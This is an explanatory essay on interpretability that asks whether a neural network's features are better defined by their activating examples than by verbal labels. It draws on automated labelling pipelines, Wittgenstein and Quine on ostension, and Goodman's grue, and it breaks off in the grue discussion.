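# Defining a neural network's features by examples instead of verbal labels

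## What does it mean to define a network feature by its examples?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data. Nobody writes its inner workings by hand, so interpretability researchers try to find out what they do. Much of this research concerns *features*, internal quantities that rise for some inputs and stay low for others. Researchers usually describe a feature with a short verbal label, such as "legal clauses". They could instead show the inputs that make the feature respond and let the reader see what those inputs have in common. People explain colours and tastes in much the same way, which philosophers call ostensive definition, or definition by pointing.

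### Neurons, features and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes long lists of numbers for every token. A *neuron* is one position in such a list, and its *activation* is the number at that position for a given input. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive.

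Many neurons respond to more than one subject. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to models storing concepts as combinations of many neurons' activations. Such a combination is a *direction* in the network's internal activity. It gives every neuron a weight, and the weighted sum of the neurons' activations is a single number that can itself serve as an activation.

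To find useful directions, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to reproduce the model's internal activity using only a few of its many units at a time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs with fewer than 60 units active at once, though some have 131,000 or more in total. Each SAE unit is a feature. The word "feature" also covers single neurons, and *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends it to any function from a model's internal representation to a number.

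Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists two labels for feature 1000 at layer 5 of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. One language model labelled it "units of measurement and technical specifications", and another labelled it "measures and quantities typically found in recipes or technical specifications". The feature is one of 24,576 in the SAE and is active on 0.056 percent of tokens, about one in 1,800. If the labels are right, then in a sentence like "add 250 ml of milk" its activation should be zero on "add" and rise sharply somewhere around "ml".

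### How a feature gets its label

People used to write labels by reading through a neuron's inputs. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and published the labels with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The procedure has stayed broadly the same since then, and Paulo and colleagues demonstrate it on a real SAE feature.

Paulo and colleagues run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active and how strongly. Then they pick out snippets that activate a given feature. Many researchers take only the *top examples*, those with the highest activations, but Paulo and colleagues also tried sampling from the whole range. Their standard set is 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. The snippets for the feature in question included "will return to about its", "want to quickly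 circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

A language model called the explainer reads the snippets and writes a phrase. Here it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return", plus a clause about reversals and shifts. Labeling a million features this way costs only about $200.

Another language model, the scorer, then tests the label on text that the explainer has not seen. It receives the label without the examples and judges which new snippets activate the feature. Given the label above, it accepted "We needed to go back to" and rejected a snippet about a baritone. In OpenAI's original test, which was stricter, the scorer had to predict the activation at each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Most labels did badly on this test, and OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons with a label that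 scored at least 0.8.

The pipeline is still in routine use, mostly with the easier test. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives the scorer ten texts, five that activate the feature and five drawn at random. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how labelling goes wrong, uses 20 activating examples and three independently written labels for each feature. Paulo and colleagues point out that random texts seldom contain the token at issue, so a good score on them doesn't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. The labels "units of measurement" and "units of measurement in recipes" could both pass.

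In this procedure, the explainer summarises examples without inspecting the network, so the label depends on which examples it gets. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for which the top examples produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activations produced a broader label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. The scorer sorted new texts correctly 74 percent of the time with the narrow label and 93 percent with the broader one.

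An explainer may write very different labels from a single neuron's top examples. Choi and colleagues print five labels for one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. The examples shown include an English notice to shareholders, a Russian passage about data sets and an Italian sentence on black holes. A label about terms from technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

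Labels for measurement features also vary, though less widely. On Neuronpedia, another feature of GPT-2 small is labeled both "mentions of physical units of measurement" and "references to 'units' in the context of measurement or quantity". The phrase "five kilograms" fits the first label but, on a plain reading, not the second. Another entry has three labels, two about lengths and one about technical specifications in general. To find out which label is right, a reader has to go back to the texts that activate the feature.

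Every label is therefore already based on examples, and the open question is whether to use the examples alone. Some researchers do so for convenience. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) names each SAE feature by listing the five distinct tokens that activated it most strongly across 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text. This method names 99 percent of the 131,072 features without using a language model to write labels. However, the tokens are listed without their sentences, so they don't show the context that the feature may need.

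### The example set, formally

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, put the idea of an example set into a definition. They worked on networks that process images. Let X be the set of all possible inputs, let fᵢ(x) be the activation of neuron i on input x, and let ηᵢ be a threshold. The example set of the neuron is then

Eᵢ = { x ∈ X : fᵢ(x) > ηᵢ }

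that is, every input on which the activation exceeds the threshold. One of their neurons, in a network that classifies scenes, activates on patches of grass near animals and not on grass with no animals nearby. Its example set holds every image patch, photographed or merely possible, that pushes the activation past η.

Nobody can list such a set in full, because it ranges over every image patch of the right size and is finite only because pixel values have limited precision. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues use the 15 images with the highest activations instead, with a mask over each to mark the region where the neuron fired. Most of what can go wrong with examples comes from the large difference between these 15 images and E as defined.

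How broad a concept appears also depends partly on the threshold η, which the researcher chooses. Suppose a measurement feature responds strongly to "kilograms" and faintly to "a pinch". A low threshold includes both in the set, but a higher one can exclude "a pinch". Raising η can remove inputs from the set but never add any. The set by itself records only which inputs passed the threshold, not how strongly the neuron responded to each.

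Labels come afterwards, and in this work the dependence of label on examples is visible in the mathematics. The system of Hernandez and colleagues picks the description d that maximises

log p(d | Eᵢ) − log p(d)

where p(d | Eᵢ) is the probability that a person would describe the examples as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. The subtraction marks down phrases so vague that they would suit almost anything. To estimate the two probabilities, the researchers showed the example sets of some 20,000 neurons to three people each and asked what the image regions had in common. The neuron enters the formula only through its example set.

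An example set conveys, at best, what a feature responds to. A neuron's function also includes what its activation does further on in the network, which a set of inputs doesn't show. Hernandez and colleagues concede that the image regions "do not completely characterize the neuron's function in the broader network", but they use them because earlier work had got useful information from such regions alone. In a simple example from OpenAI, a neuron that activates on full stops might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might track the number of sentences. The example set would be the same in both cases. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

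### Extension, intension and pointing

Logic and the philosophy of language have terms for what labels and examples each supply. The *extension* of a concept is everything it applies to. For "planet in the solar system", the extension is the eight planets from Mercury to Neptune. The *intension* is the condition, or way of thinking, that picks those things out. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe are the only people in a small firm who have keys to the front door, and also the only ones who can work the boiler. "Keyholder" and "person who can work the boiler" then have the same extension but different intensions. If the firm gives a key to a new colleague who can't work the boiler, only the extension of "keyholder" changes.

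An *ostensive definition* explains what a term means by pointing to instances of it, whereas a dictionary definition states a condition in words. A paint shop customer who does not know the word "teal" will learn more from a colour card than from a sentence about the proportions of blue and green.

A feature's extension is the set of inputs that activate it. A label gives an intension, a description from which the reader must work out which inputs qualify. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposes two tests, one of which treats a label as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to the concept. By that standard, the label "units of measurement" is wrong if the feature doesn't activate on "furlong" or if it activates on bare numbers.

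An example set starts with some members of the feature's extension rather than a condition, and the reader has to find a condition that covers them. This is a fairly pure form of ostensive definition, because the term being defined, "feature 1000 at layer 5", is only a serial number with no earlier meaning.

### Why drop the label?

One practical reason to define a feature by its examples is that a label adds a step where errors can enter. Feldhus and Kopf note that a label's wording changes with the prompt and the model that writes it, and that language models tend to write summaries that are too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, asked a language model to write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples. In preliminary trials, adding an automatic label to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The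 researchers attributed this to the labels being too general and imprecise, so better labels might not have this effect.

Some features may have no short expression in words, which is a deeper reason to define them by examples. OpenAI raised the possibility in 2023 that a neuron might represent several unrelated concepts at once, or a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words are inadequate because humans and machines have differing concepts. They propose coining new words, so they would still describe features in language. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, go further and question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning "succinctly expressible in words". They consider a feature interpretable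 if a person can grasp it intuitively and so tell inputs that activate it from those that do not, and they propose measuring interpretability this way, without labels.

It is hard to say how many features are really like this. A label's low score is only weak evidence that no phrase fits the feature, because the label's writer may have missed a good one. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and its scores rose when it revised them against possible counterexamples. A year later, Choi and colleagues' automatic labels scored slightly better than human ones on their automated measure, averaging 0.61 against 0.55. Some of the features that seemed impossible to put into words in 2023 were probably just badly described.

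If wordless features do exist, one view is that examples can convey them without language. The reader looks at the inputs, learns the pattern the way people learn a colour, and can then sort new inputs without ever putting the pattern into words. The sceptical view is that examples are ambiguous in the same way that Wittgenstein and Quine found pointing to be. Fifteen photographs of grass near animals are also photographs of grass, of animals outdoors and perhaps of farmland in daylight, and someone who sees only the photographs still has to guess which of these the neuron responds to.

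## Why did Wittgenstein and Quine hold that pointing is ambiguous?

Doubts like those the grass photographs raise are much older than neural networks, and Wittgenstein and Quine gave them their modern form. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, argued that a listener can take any act of pointing in several ways, and that pointing explains a word only to someone who already knows what sort of word it is. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, argued that further pointing can never rule out some of the alternatives. Wittgenstein was describing how people teach and use words, while Quine was asking what evidence could show what another person's words refer to.

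### Augustine and the builders

Wittgenstein opens with a passage from Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine recalls that as a child he watched his elders name an object and move towards it, and so grasped that the sound was the object's name. Their faces, glances and tone of voice helped him see what they meant. Wittgenstein finds in this passage a picture of language in which every word stands for an object and a sentence is a combination of names. The picture fits "table", "bread" and people's names much better than it fits "five". In his example, a shopkeeper receives a slip reading "five red apples". He opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" in a table of colour samples, and counts to five, taking out one apple of that colour at each number. He uses each word differently, and he never needs an object for "five" to stand for.

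Wittgenstein accepts that Augustine describes a real system of communication, though not everything that people call language. He invents a language that fits the description. A builder calls "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call. If a whole tribe spoke only this language, its children would learn it by training. A teacher would point to a slab, draw the child's attention to it and say "slab".

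In section 6 Wittgenstein calls this ostensive teaching rather than ostensive definition, because the child cannot yet ask what anything is called. The teaching may lead the child to picture a slab on hearing the word, but the builder doesn't call out words to produce pictures. The assistant understands "Slab!" if he acts on it correctly. Pointing helps to produce this understanding only together with the rest of the training, and Wittgenstein adds that with different training the same pointing would have led to a quite different understanding. The children might have learnt to step back whenever they heard "slab", for instance. He compares the case to a brake lever, which is a lever only while it is connected to the rest of the mechanism.

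Unlike a child learning a first language, an adult who looks through a feature's example set already has a language and can ask what the examples share, so the set can work as a definition for them. Someone who sorted inputs one by one and heard only "right" or "wrong" would be closer to the child's position.

### Two nuts and a sheet of paper

Having a language doesn't remove the ambiguity. In section 28 a speaker points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". Wittgenstein considers this definition perfectly exact, yet the listener may suppose that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. A listener could also make the opposite mistake and take a name meant for the group as a numeral. If the speaker points to a person and gives the person's name, the listener might take it for the name of a colour, a race or even a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concludes that "an ostensive definition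 can be variously interpreted in every case".

One way to remove the ambiguity is to say "This number is called 'two'". That works if the listener understands "number", but somebody must have explained that word too, presumably in other words that may themselves have needed explaining. Wittgenstein thinks explanation is still possible. He rejects the claim that there is no last definition, comparing it to the claim that a road has no last house because one can always build another. Whether the listener needs the word "number" depends on whether they would misunderstand the definition without it, which varies with the person and the circumstances. How they use "two" afterwards will show how they understood the definition.

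In section 33, Wittgenstein considers the objection that the listener needs no mastery of language and only has to guess whether the speaker is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number. He replies by asking the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number. The finger need not move. People will say that they meant something different each time, or that they concentrated on the colour, and he asks how they did that. Someone attending to the blue of a vase might cover its outline with a hand, or try to remember where they saw that blue before. Someone attending to its shape might trace it, or squint so that the colour blurs. He finds no single act that occurs every time a person means the colour.

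According to Wittgenstein, a listener can misunderstand what a speaker is pointing to even if the speaker does the same thing every time they mean an object's shape. Suppose the speaker always follows the object's outline with their eyes. They do this while pointing to a round object and saying "That is called a 'circle'". The listener sees the eyes move, and even feels what the speaker feels, but can still take the word differently. The misunderstanding might come out only later, when somebody asks the listener to point to a circle and they pick a square of the same colour.

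The masks in Hernandez and colleagues' images have the same limit. A mask can pick out one patch of grass precisely, but not the patch's colour as opposed to its texture.

### When pointing succeeds

Wittgenstein accepts ostensive definition. He says a speaker can use pointing to define things such as proper names, colours, materials, numerals and points of the compass. Section 43 contains his famous statement that in a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and he ends it by remarking that people sometimes explain a name's meaning by pointing to its bearer.

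Wittgenstein held that pointing can explain a word when "the overall role of the word in language is clear". Pointing and saying "That is called 'sepia'" will help a listener who knows that the speaker is explaining a colour word. In his chess example, "This is the king" can teach someone which piece is the king if they have learnt all the rules without ever seeing a chess set, or if they picked up the game by watching others and never put a rule into words. It can also help a complete beginner who has played other games and knows what a piece in a game is. Someone who lacked even this knowledge would learn only that a certain bit of wood has a name.

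Wittgenstein therefore disputes the idea that pointing comes first and that people build language on it. He says that Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a strange country and "already had a language, only not this one". Such a newcomer learns words from ostensive definitions, but has to guess what the definitions mean and sometimes guesses wrong.

Wittgenstein considers explanations in words no safer than pointing. He notes that if we add "colour" or "length" to a definition, people can take those words in more than one way too. In a note beside section 30, he asks whether one could define "red" by pointing to something that isn't red, much as one might explain "modest" to a foreigner by pointing to an arrogant man and saying "That man is not modest". He grants that this is ambiguous but does not count it as an argument against the method, because "Any definition can be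 misunderstood." The label "grass near animals" is also ambiguous, though in different ways from the photographs. Its reader doesn't know how near the animal must be, or whether a statue of a cow would count.

Wittgenstein also questions whether samples lie outside language. In an expanded version of the builders' language, the builder shows a colour sample while giving an order, and the assistant brings slabs of that colour. In section 16, Wittgenstein lets the reader decide whether the sample is part of the language, but thinks it most natural to count samples among the language's instruments. On this view, a researcher who replaces a feature's label with its examples is still using an instrument of language.

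Wittgenstein's condition about the word's role is harder to meet for features than for colours. The customer in the paint shop knows that "teal" is a colour before looking at the card. A reader who opens the page for feature 1000 at layer 5 doesn't know whether the feature responds to a word, a topic, a grammatical form or a position in the sentence. Nobody can tell them in advance, because people look at the examples to find this out.

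### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagines a case with no shared language. A linguist sets out to translate the language of a previously uncontacted people. She has no interpreter, so her only evidence is how the speakers behave and what happens around them.

A rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unfamiliar language says "Gavagai". A linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation, but she can't test it just by waiting for more remarks. Suppose the language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker volunteers only one at a time, so she can't learn by listening that he would also have agreed to "Animal" whenever he said "Rabbit". She has to ask him, which requires recognising "yes" and "no". Gestures are unreliable, since in some places they are nearly the reverse of ours. She notices that he answers questions with "Evet" or "Yok", so she repeats his own statements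 back to him and takes the answer she usually gets as "yes". She can then ask "Gavagai?" in different situations. She finds that he assents and dissents in the same situations as an English speaker asked "Rabbit?"

Quine makes this evidence precise with a notion that he calls stimulus meaning. A stimulation is a pattern of light, sound and so on that reaches the speaker's senses over a short period. Quine uses stimulations instead of rabbits because a good counterfeit rabbit would get the same answer. The *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence S, for one speaker at one time, is the set

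A(S) = { s : for some other stimulation s′, the speaker would dissent from S after s′ and then assent to S after s }

The clause about s′ ensures that s actually prompts the assent. A speaker who knows that someone is away tracking a giraffe will agree that he is all day, whatever the speaker sees, and those irrelevant sights should not count. The negative stimulus meaning is defined in the same way, with "assent" and "dissent" exchanged, and the full stimulus meaning is the affirmative and negative meanings together.

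A(S) is much like a neuron's example set, except that its members are cases that prompt assent instead of cases that push activation above the threshold. Like the full example set, it includes cases that never occur, so a linguist could not collect all of it in practice. Quine argues that even if she knew all of A("Gavagai") and found that it matched A("Rabbit") exactly, she would not know what objects "gavagai" applies to.

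In Quine's example, the word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to *rabbit stages* (brief segments of a rabbit's life), or to *undetached rabbit parts*, such as an ear or a foot still on the animal. Quine also suggests that it might name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or the abstract property of rabbithood. Whenever a rabbit is in view, a rabbit stage and some undetached rabbit parts are too, so the speaker would assent to "gavagai" on the same occasions under every reading.

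More pointing will not show a linguist whether a speaker's word means a rabbit, a stage of a rabbit or a part of one, because a finger that points to a rabbit also points to a stage and a part of it. If she moves her finger to the ear, she is still pointing to a rabbit. When she translates the word as "rabbit", she assumes that the speaker resembles her enough to have a short word for whole rabbits and none for their stages or parts. In *Ontological Relativity*, lectures published in 1968, Quine calls this assumption sensible and recommends no other, but he argues that the linguist brings it with her and doesn't find it in her evidence.

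### Questions about sameness

Quine had earlier described a case in which repeated pointing does work. In his essay *Identity, Ostension, and Hypostasis* (1950), a speaker wants to explain the name of the Cayster, a river in ancient Lydia. Pointing at the river once leaves open whether the name belongs to the river or to the water, which in two days will be partly in the Aegean Sea. If the listener knows what a river is, the speaker can say "this river". Otherwise, the speaker can come back two days later, point again and repeat "This is the Cayster". The name must now cover something present on both occasions. Each further pointing, at other times and at other places along the bank, removes more alternatives, until the listener, who already tends to favour natural groupings, understands what the name refers to.

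This works because the speaker implies that the object is the same each time. The linguist could similarly ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" while pointing first to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot. If the native speaker says yes, "gavagai" can't apply to undetached parts, because the ear is not the foot. Pointing to one rabbit in the morning and again in the evening would test in the same way whether "gavagai" applies to rabbit stages. She could also ask whether there is one gavagai here or two.

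But to ask these questions, she must already know which expression in the language means "the same as". Quine argues in *Ontological Relativity* that if one complete translation scheme translates an expression as "is the same as", another might translate it as "belongs with". Her question about the ear and the foot then becomes "Does this rabbit part belong with that one?", and the correct answer is still yes. "Are there one or two?" becomes a question about how many animals the parts belong to. The linguist could adjust the plural, the articles, the pronouns and the word "is" to match. Quine maintains in *Word and Object* that these devices depend on one another, so she can change several at once and keep every sentence in agreement with the speaker's behaviour.

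Quine accepts that the linguist can discover what the speaker finds similar, as she could even with an animal that cannot speak. But she needs to know when the speaker judges things to be one and the same, which is different from judging them to be alike.

Quine concludes that there is no further fact about reference for the linguist to find, a thesis known as the inscrutability of reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* distinguishes this argument, which Quine called the argument "from below", from his argument "from above" for the indeterminacy of translation. The difficulty is smaller among people who share a language. An English speaker will deny that all bachelors are parts of bachelors and vice versa, which distinguishes "bachelor" from "part of a bachelor", but this test takes the meaning of "all" and "are"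 for granted.

### Sepia and the petrol gauge

Quine thought that some words are easier to teach by pointing than "gavagai". In *Ontological Relativity* he takes up Wittgenstein's "sepia" and says that a learner could master it from samples alone, without being told that it is a colour. The learner might need many samples to rule out guesses based on shape or material and to find out how far the shade may vary. They would also depend on an inborn sense of which things are alike, the subject of Quine's later essay "Natural Kinds". "Rabbit" is harder because a person must know where one rabbit ends and the next begins to use it properly. Quine holds that pointing alone cannot teach this, however long it goes on. "Sepia" avoids the problem because, like "water", it isn't a word for things that people count.

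The lectures also describe *deferred ostension*, in which a person points to one thing to indicate another. Quine's example is a driver who points to the gauge to show that there is petrol in the tank. He finds the same pattern in explanations of words. A speaker who points to grass to explain the adjective "green" is pointing directly at something green. If the speaker wants to introduce "green" as the name of a colour, considered as an abstract object, the gesture is the same but the pointing is deferred, because an abstract object has no location. The pointing is also deferred when someone explains which letter alpha is by pointing to an inscription of it. The listener has to work out how the thing pointed to is connected to the thing the speaker means, because the gesture doesn't show this.

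Example sets may contain deferred pointing without the reader noticing. If OpenAI's full-stop neuron were counting sentences, the highlighted full stops would indicate the count as a petrol gauge indicates the petrol in the tank, and a reader who studied only the full stops would miss the counting.

### Replies to Quine

The best-known replies try to show that the rival readings of "gavagai" fail once the word is combined with others. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2007) sets out two of them. Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that a translator who reads "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" has no good account of "white" in cases such as a brown rabbit with one white foot.

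- If "white" applies only to things that are themselves white, the foot is a white gavagai, and the speaker should assent to "white gavagai" in front of a brown rabbit.
- If "white" applies only to the parts of white rabbits, this problem goes away, but "white house" now comes out wrong.
- If "white" applies to the parts of any white thing, the foot is itself a white thing with parts, so the brown rabbit counts as white again.

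Jerry Fodor gave a simpler reply in 1993. Suppose the language also has a word for ears. If the word we translate as "rabbit" meant "undetached rabbit part", the sentence "This is an ear and a rabbit" would be true of a rabbit's ear, but speakers would not accept it.

Evans relied on tense to argue against rabbit stages. A momentary stage that exists now did not exist a minute ago, so a translator has to explain how "a rabbit was running" can be true. Evans thought the explanations either made whatever is true of one stage true of every stage of the same rabbit, or made "a rabbit was running" true when the rabbit no longer exists. Crispin Wright and Mark Richard both answered these arguments in 1997, and Williams finds their answers convincing.

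Williams notes that nobody in this debate had spelled out the rival interpretations in detail, and then spells out three for a fragment of English. "Rabbit" applies to whole rabbits extended through time in one, to momentary stages in another, and to point-sized parts in the third. The version with parts can meet Evans's objection by letting "white" depend on what people are talking about. When they are discussing rabbits, a part counts as white if the whole rabbit it belongs to has a white surface, and when they are discussing feet, it counts as white if the foot it belongs to does. The brown rabbit then has a white foot without being a white rabbit.

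Fodor's objection is harder to answer. Suppose somebody tugs the white ear of a black rabbit and says that this is a white ear but also a mostly black rabbit. Ordinary listeners would hear a pun, but according to the theory of parts the remark is literally true. Williams looks for a principled way to rule out such sentences and does not find a satisfactory one.

Williams judges Quine's case strong for rabbit stages and weaker for rabbit parts. One might object that a hutch with a single rabbit in it on Tuesday contains infinitely many rabbit stages, so the count is wrong. A defender of stages can reply that people count two stages as one rabbit whenever they belong to the same animal, which is the kind of adjustment to "same" that Quine had in mind. Williams adds that critics could still appeal to something other than speakers' assent, such as simplicity. Evans had already made such an appeal,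 suggesting that words apply to objects whose boundaries speakers are sensitive to, because an account of the language that respects those boundaries is simpler.

Neither Evans nor Fodor claims that more pointing would have helped. Their evidence comes from how the word is used with other words, such as "white" and "ear", and with the past tense. This supports Wittgenstein's condition and gives little reason to think that examples alone can convey a concept.

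### Three ambiguities

Wittgenstein's and Quine's examples involve different kinds of ambiguity, and some kinds matter more than others for predicting when a feature will activate.

In an *ambiguity of aspect*, the examples share several properties and the listener can't tell which one is meant. Wittgenstein raises it with the sheet of paper and the vase, and Quine with the learner who wonders whether "sepia" is a shape or a material. A listener who has seen only a blue vase might think that "blue" means vase-shaped. That listener would have the wrong extension for the word, because blue things and vase-shaped things are different sets. The mistake is fairly easy to correct with a blue book and a red vase, since each has only one of the two properties.

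An *ambiguity of continuation* can remain after the listener has found the right aspect. Suppose two people know that "sepia" is a colour and have seen the same twenty samples. They agree about all twenty, but when a paler brown turns up, one calls it sepia and the other doesn't, because their rules differ only on cases that neither had seen. Quine raises this problem when he describes learning "Cayster" as an induction, in which the listener infers the rest of the river from the stretches that the speaker has pointed out. Wittgenstein comes to it later in the *Investigations*, with a pupil who continues a series of numbers in an unexpected way, and Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke turned it into a general problem about unseen cases. This ambiguity also concerns the extension. More samples can settle whether the paler brown is sepia, but there will always be other shades that they leave unsettled.

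In an *ambiguity between coextensive concepts*, two concepts apply to exactly the same cases, as "keyholder" and "person who can work the boiler" did in the small firm. Quine's standard example, from *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), is "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which perhaps apply to the same animals. He doesn't discuss pointing there, but if they do, any animal a teacher points to as an example of one is also an example of the other. A learner who picked up the wrong concept would still sort every animal correctly, because the two concepts have the same extension.

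Two concepts that apply to the same things in practice may differ in unusual cases. "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" are two names for one American coin, with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. Quine imagines a fake with the Indian's head but a different back. A novice who examined it might decide that some Indian nickels are not buffalo nickels, while an expert would conclude that the coin was a fraud. Researchers can likewise test a network by writing texts or editing images that would never turn up in ordinary data. Such tests can distinguish two descriptions unless the descriptions agree on every possible input.

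In Quine's gavagai case, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are not coextensive, since a rabbit's ear is a rabbit part but not a rabbit. But the two terms fit exactly the same scenes, and a feature's extension consists of inputs, such as whole images, rather than the objects in them. If a neuron activates on every image with a rabbit in it, it also activates on every image with an undetached rabbit part in it, so the two descriptions predict the same activations. For a feature, Quine's puzzle therefore becomes an ambiguity between coextensive concepts. In his 1950 essay, Quine requires only that someone learning "square" know when to expect others to apply the word and when not. A person could meet that standard for the rabbit neuron without deciding between rabbits and their parts. They would not meet it if they mistook the aspect and thought the neuron responded to fur, because they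 would wrongly expect it to activate on a photograph of a cat.

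## How much of a concept's extension can a set of examples fix?

Mistakes of aspect and of continuation both give a reader the wrong extension. One can count the extensions that a set of examples leaves open, but the number depends far less on the examples than on which extensions the reader was willing to consider before seeing them.

### Sixteen sentences

Suppose only four yes/no attributes of a sentence could matter to a feature: whether it names a unit of measurement, whether it comes from a recipe, whether it contains a digit, and whether it is in the past tense. These have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and one sentence can stand for each. The feature's extension either includes or excludes each of the sixteen sentences, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible extensions.

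A labelled example pairs a sentence x with a label y, which records whether the feature activates on x. The example is positive if it does and negative if it doesn't. Let C be the class of extensions that the learner considers possible, and let S be the set of examples so far. The candidates that remain are

Cons(S, C) = { c ∈ C : c(x) = y for every (x, y) ∈ S }

where c(x) is the label that candidate c gives to x. The notation, short for "consistent", comes from Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*. The examples fix the whole extension if exactly one candidate remains. They can also fix part of it, because if all the remaining candidates agree about a sentence, the learner knows how the feature will respond to it.

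If the learner allows every subset of the sixteen sentences, each example removes exactly half of the remaining candidates. Four positive examples leave 2¹² = 4,096 candidates, and each of the twelve unseen sentences belongs to exactly half of them, so the examples give no evidence about whether any of the twelve fits the concept. More examples don't help with the sentences still unseen. Even after fifteen, two candidates remain, one with the last sentence and one without it.

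Now suppose the learner assumes that the extension is defined by a *conjunction*, which requires a yes on, requires a no on, or ignores each of the four attributes. "Names a unit and comes from a recipe" and "contains no digit" are both conjunctions. There are 3⁴ = 81 conjunctions, including the one that ignores every attribute and so covers all sixteen sentences.

Suppose the feature responds to units of measurement in recipes. It activates on "Add 250 ml of milk", which has a unit, a recipe, a digit and no past tense. For each attribute, the conjunction must either require the value found in this sentence or ignore the attribute, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 candidates. The feature also activates on "We stirred in a cup of sugar", which has no digit and is in the past tense. The conjunction must therefore ignore both digits and tense, and four candidates remain: "unit in a recipe", "unit", "recipe"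 and "every sentence". The feature does not activate on "This bottle holds 250 ml", which differs from the milk sentence only in not coming from a recipe, so the conjunction must require a recipe. Nor does it activate on "Add 2 eggs", which differs from the milk sentence only in having no unit, so the conjunction must also require a unit, which leaves only "unit in a recipe".

| Sentence and response | Candidates left, any extension allowed | Candidates left, conjunctions only |
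|---|---|---|
| None yet | 65,536 | 81 |
| "Add 250 ml of milk" activates the feature | 32,768 | 16 |
| "We stirred in a cup of sugar" activates it | 16,384 | 4 |
| "This bottle holds 250 ml" does not | 8,192 | 2 |
| "Add 2 eggs" does not | 4,096 | 1 |

The assumption about conjunctions removed 65,455 candidates before the learner had seen a single sentence. The four examples removed the other 80.

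More positives could not have replaced the negatives. Two other sentences in the sixteen also have a unit and come from a recipe. Adding them as positives would complete the feature's extension but leave the same four candidates. "Every sentence" fits any set of positives, so while it is a candidate, positives can never show that the feature is inactive on any sentence.

The negatives also have to be near misses. "Bus 9 stops here" has neither a unit nor a recipe, so it rules out only the candidate "every sentence" and leaves the other three, however many similar sentences are added. The random texts in the usual scoring test are weak evidence for the same reason.

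The gap between the two columns widens quickly as attributes are added. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives a similar example in which the concept to learn is "good days on which to play tennis". Each day has four attributes, one with three possible values and the others with two. This gives 24 kinds of day, which can form 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 different sets. Only 109 of these sets are simple concepts, counting the concept that no day satisfies. With forty yes/no attributes, 64 examples could be enough to find the right simple concept if each one halved the number of candidates. A learner who allowed every set would need more than a trillion examples. Yudkowsky concludes that learning "is nearly all inductive bias", meaning that it depends almost entirely on what the learner rules out in advance.

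### Grue and quus

The examples alone can't justify considering only conjunctions. For any candidate that fits the examples, we can make another by changing its label for one sentence the learner has not seen. The new candidate fits the examples just as well, so they give no reason to exclude it. Conjunctions may have worked for other features, but those features are more examples, so the same argument applies to them.

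The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this argument its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. From this same evidence, someone who generalises with "green" expects emeralds first examined after the date to be green, while someone who generalises with "grue" expects them to be blue.

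Whether "green" or "grue" counts as the simpler property depends on the vocabulary a person starts with. To answer the objection that "grue" is contrived because it mentions a date, Goodman introduced "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" contrived.

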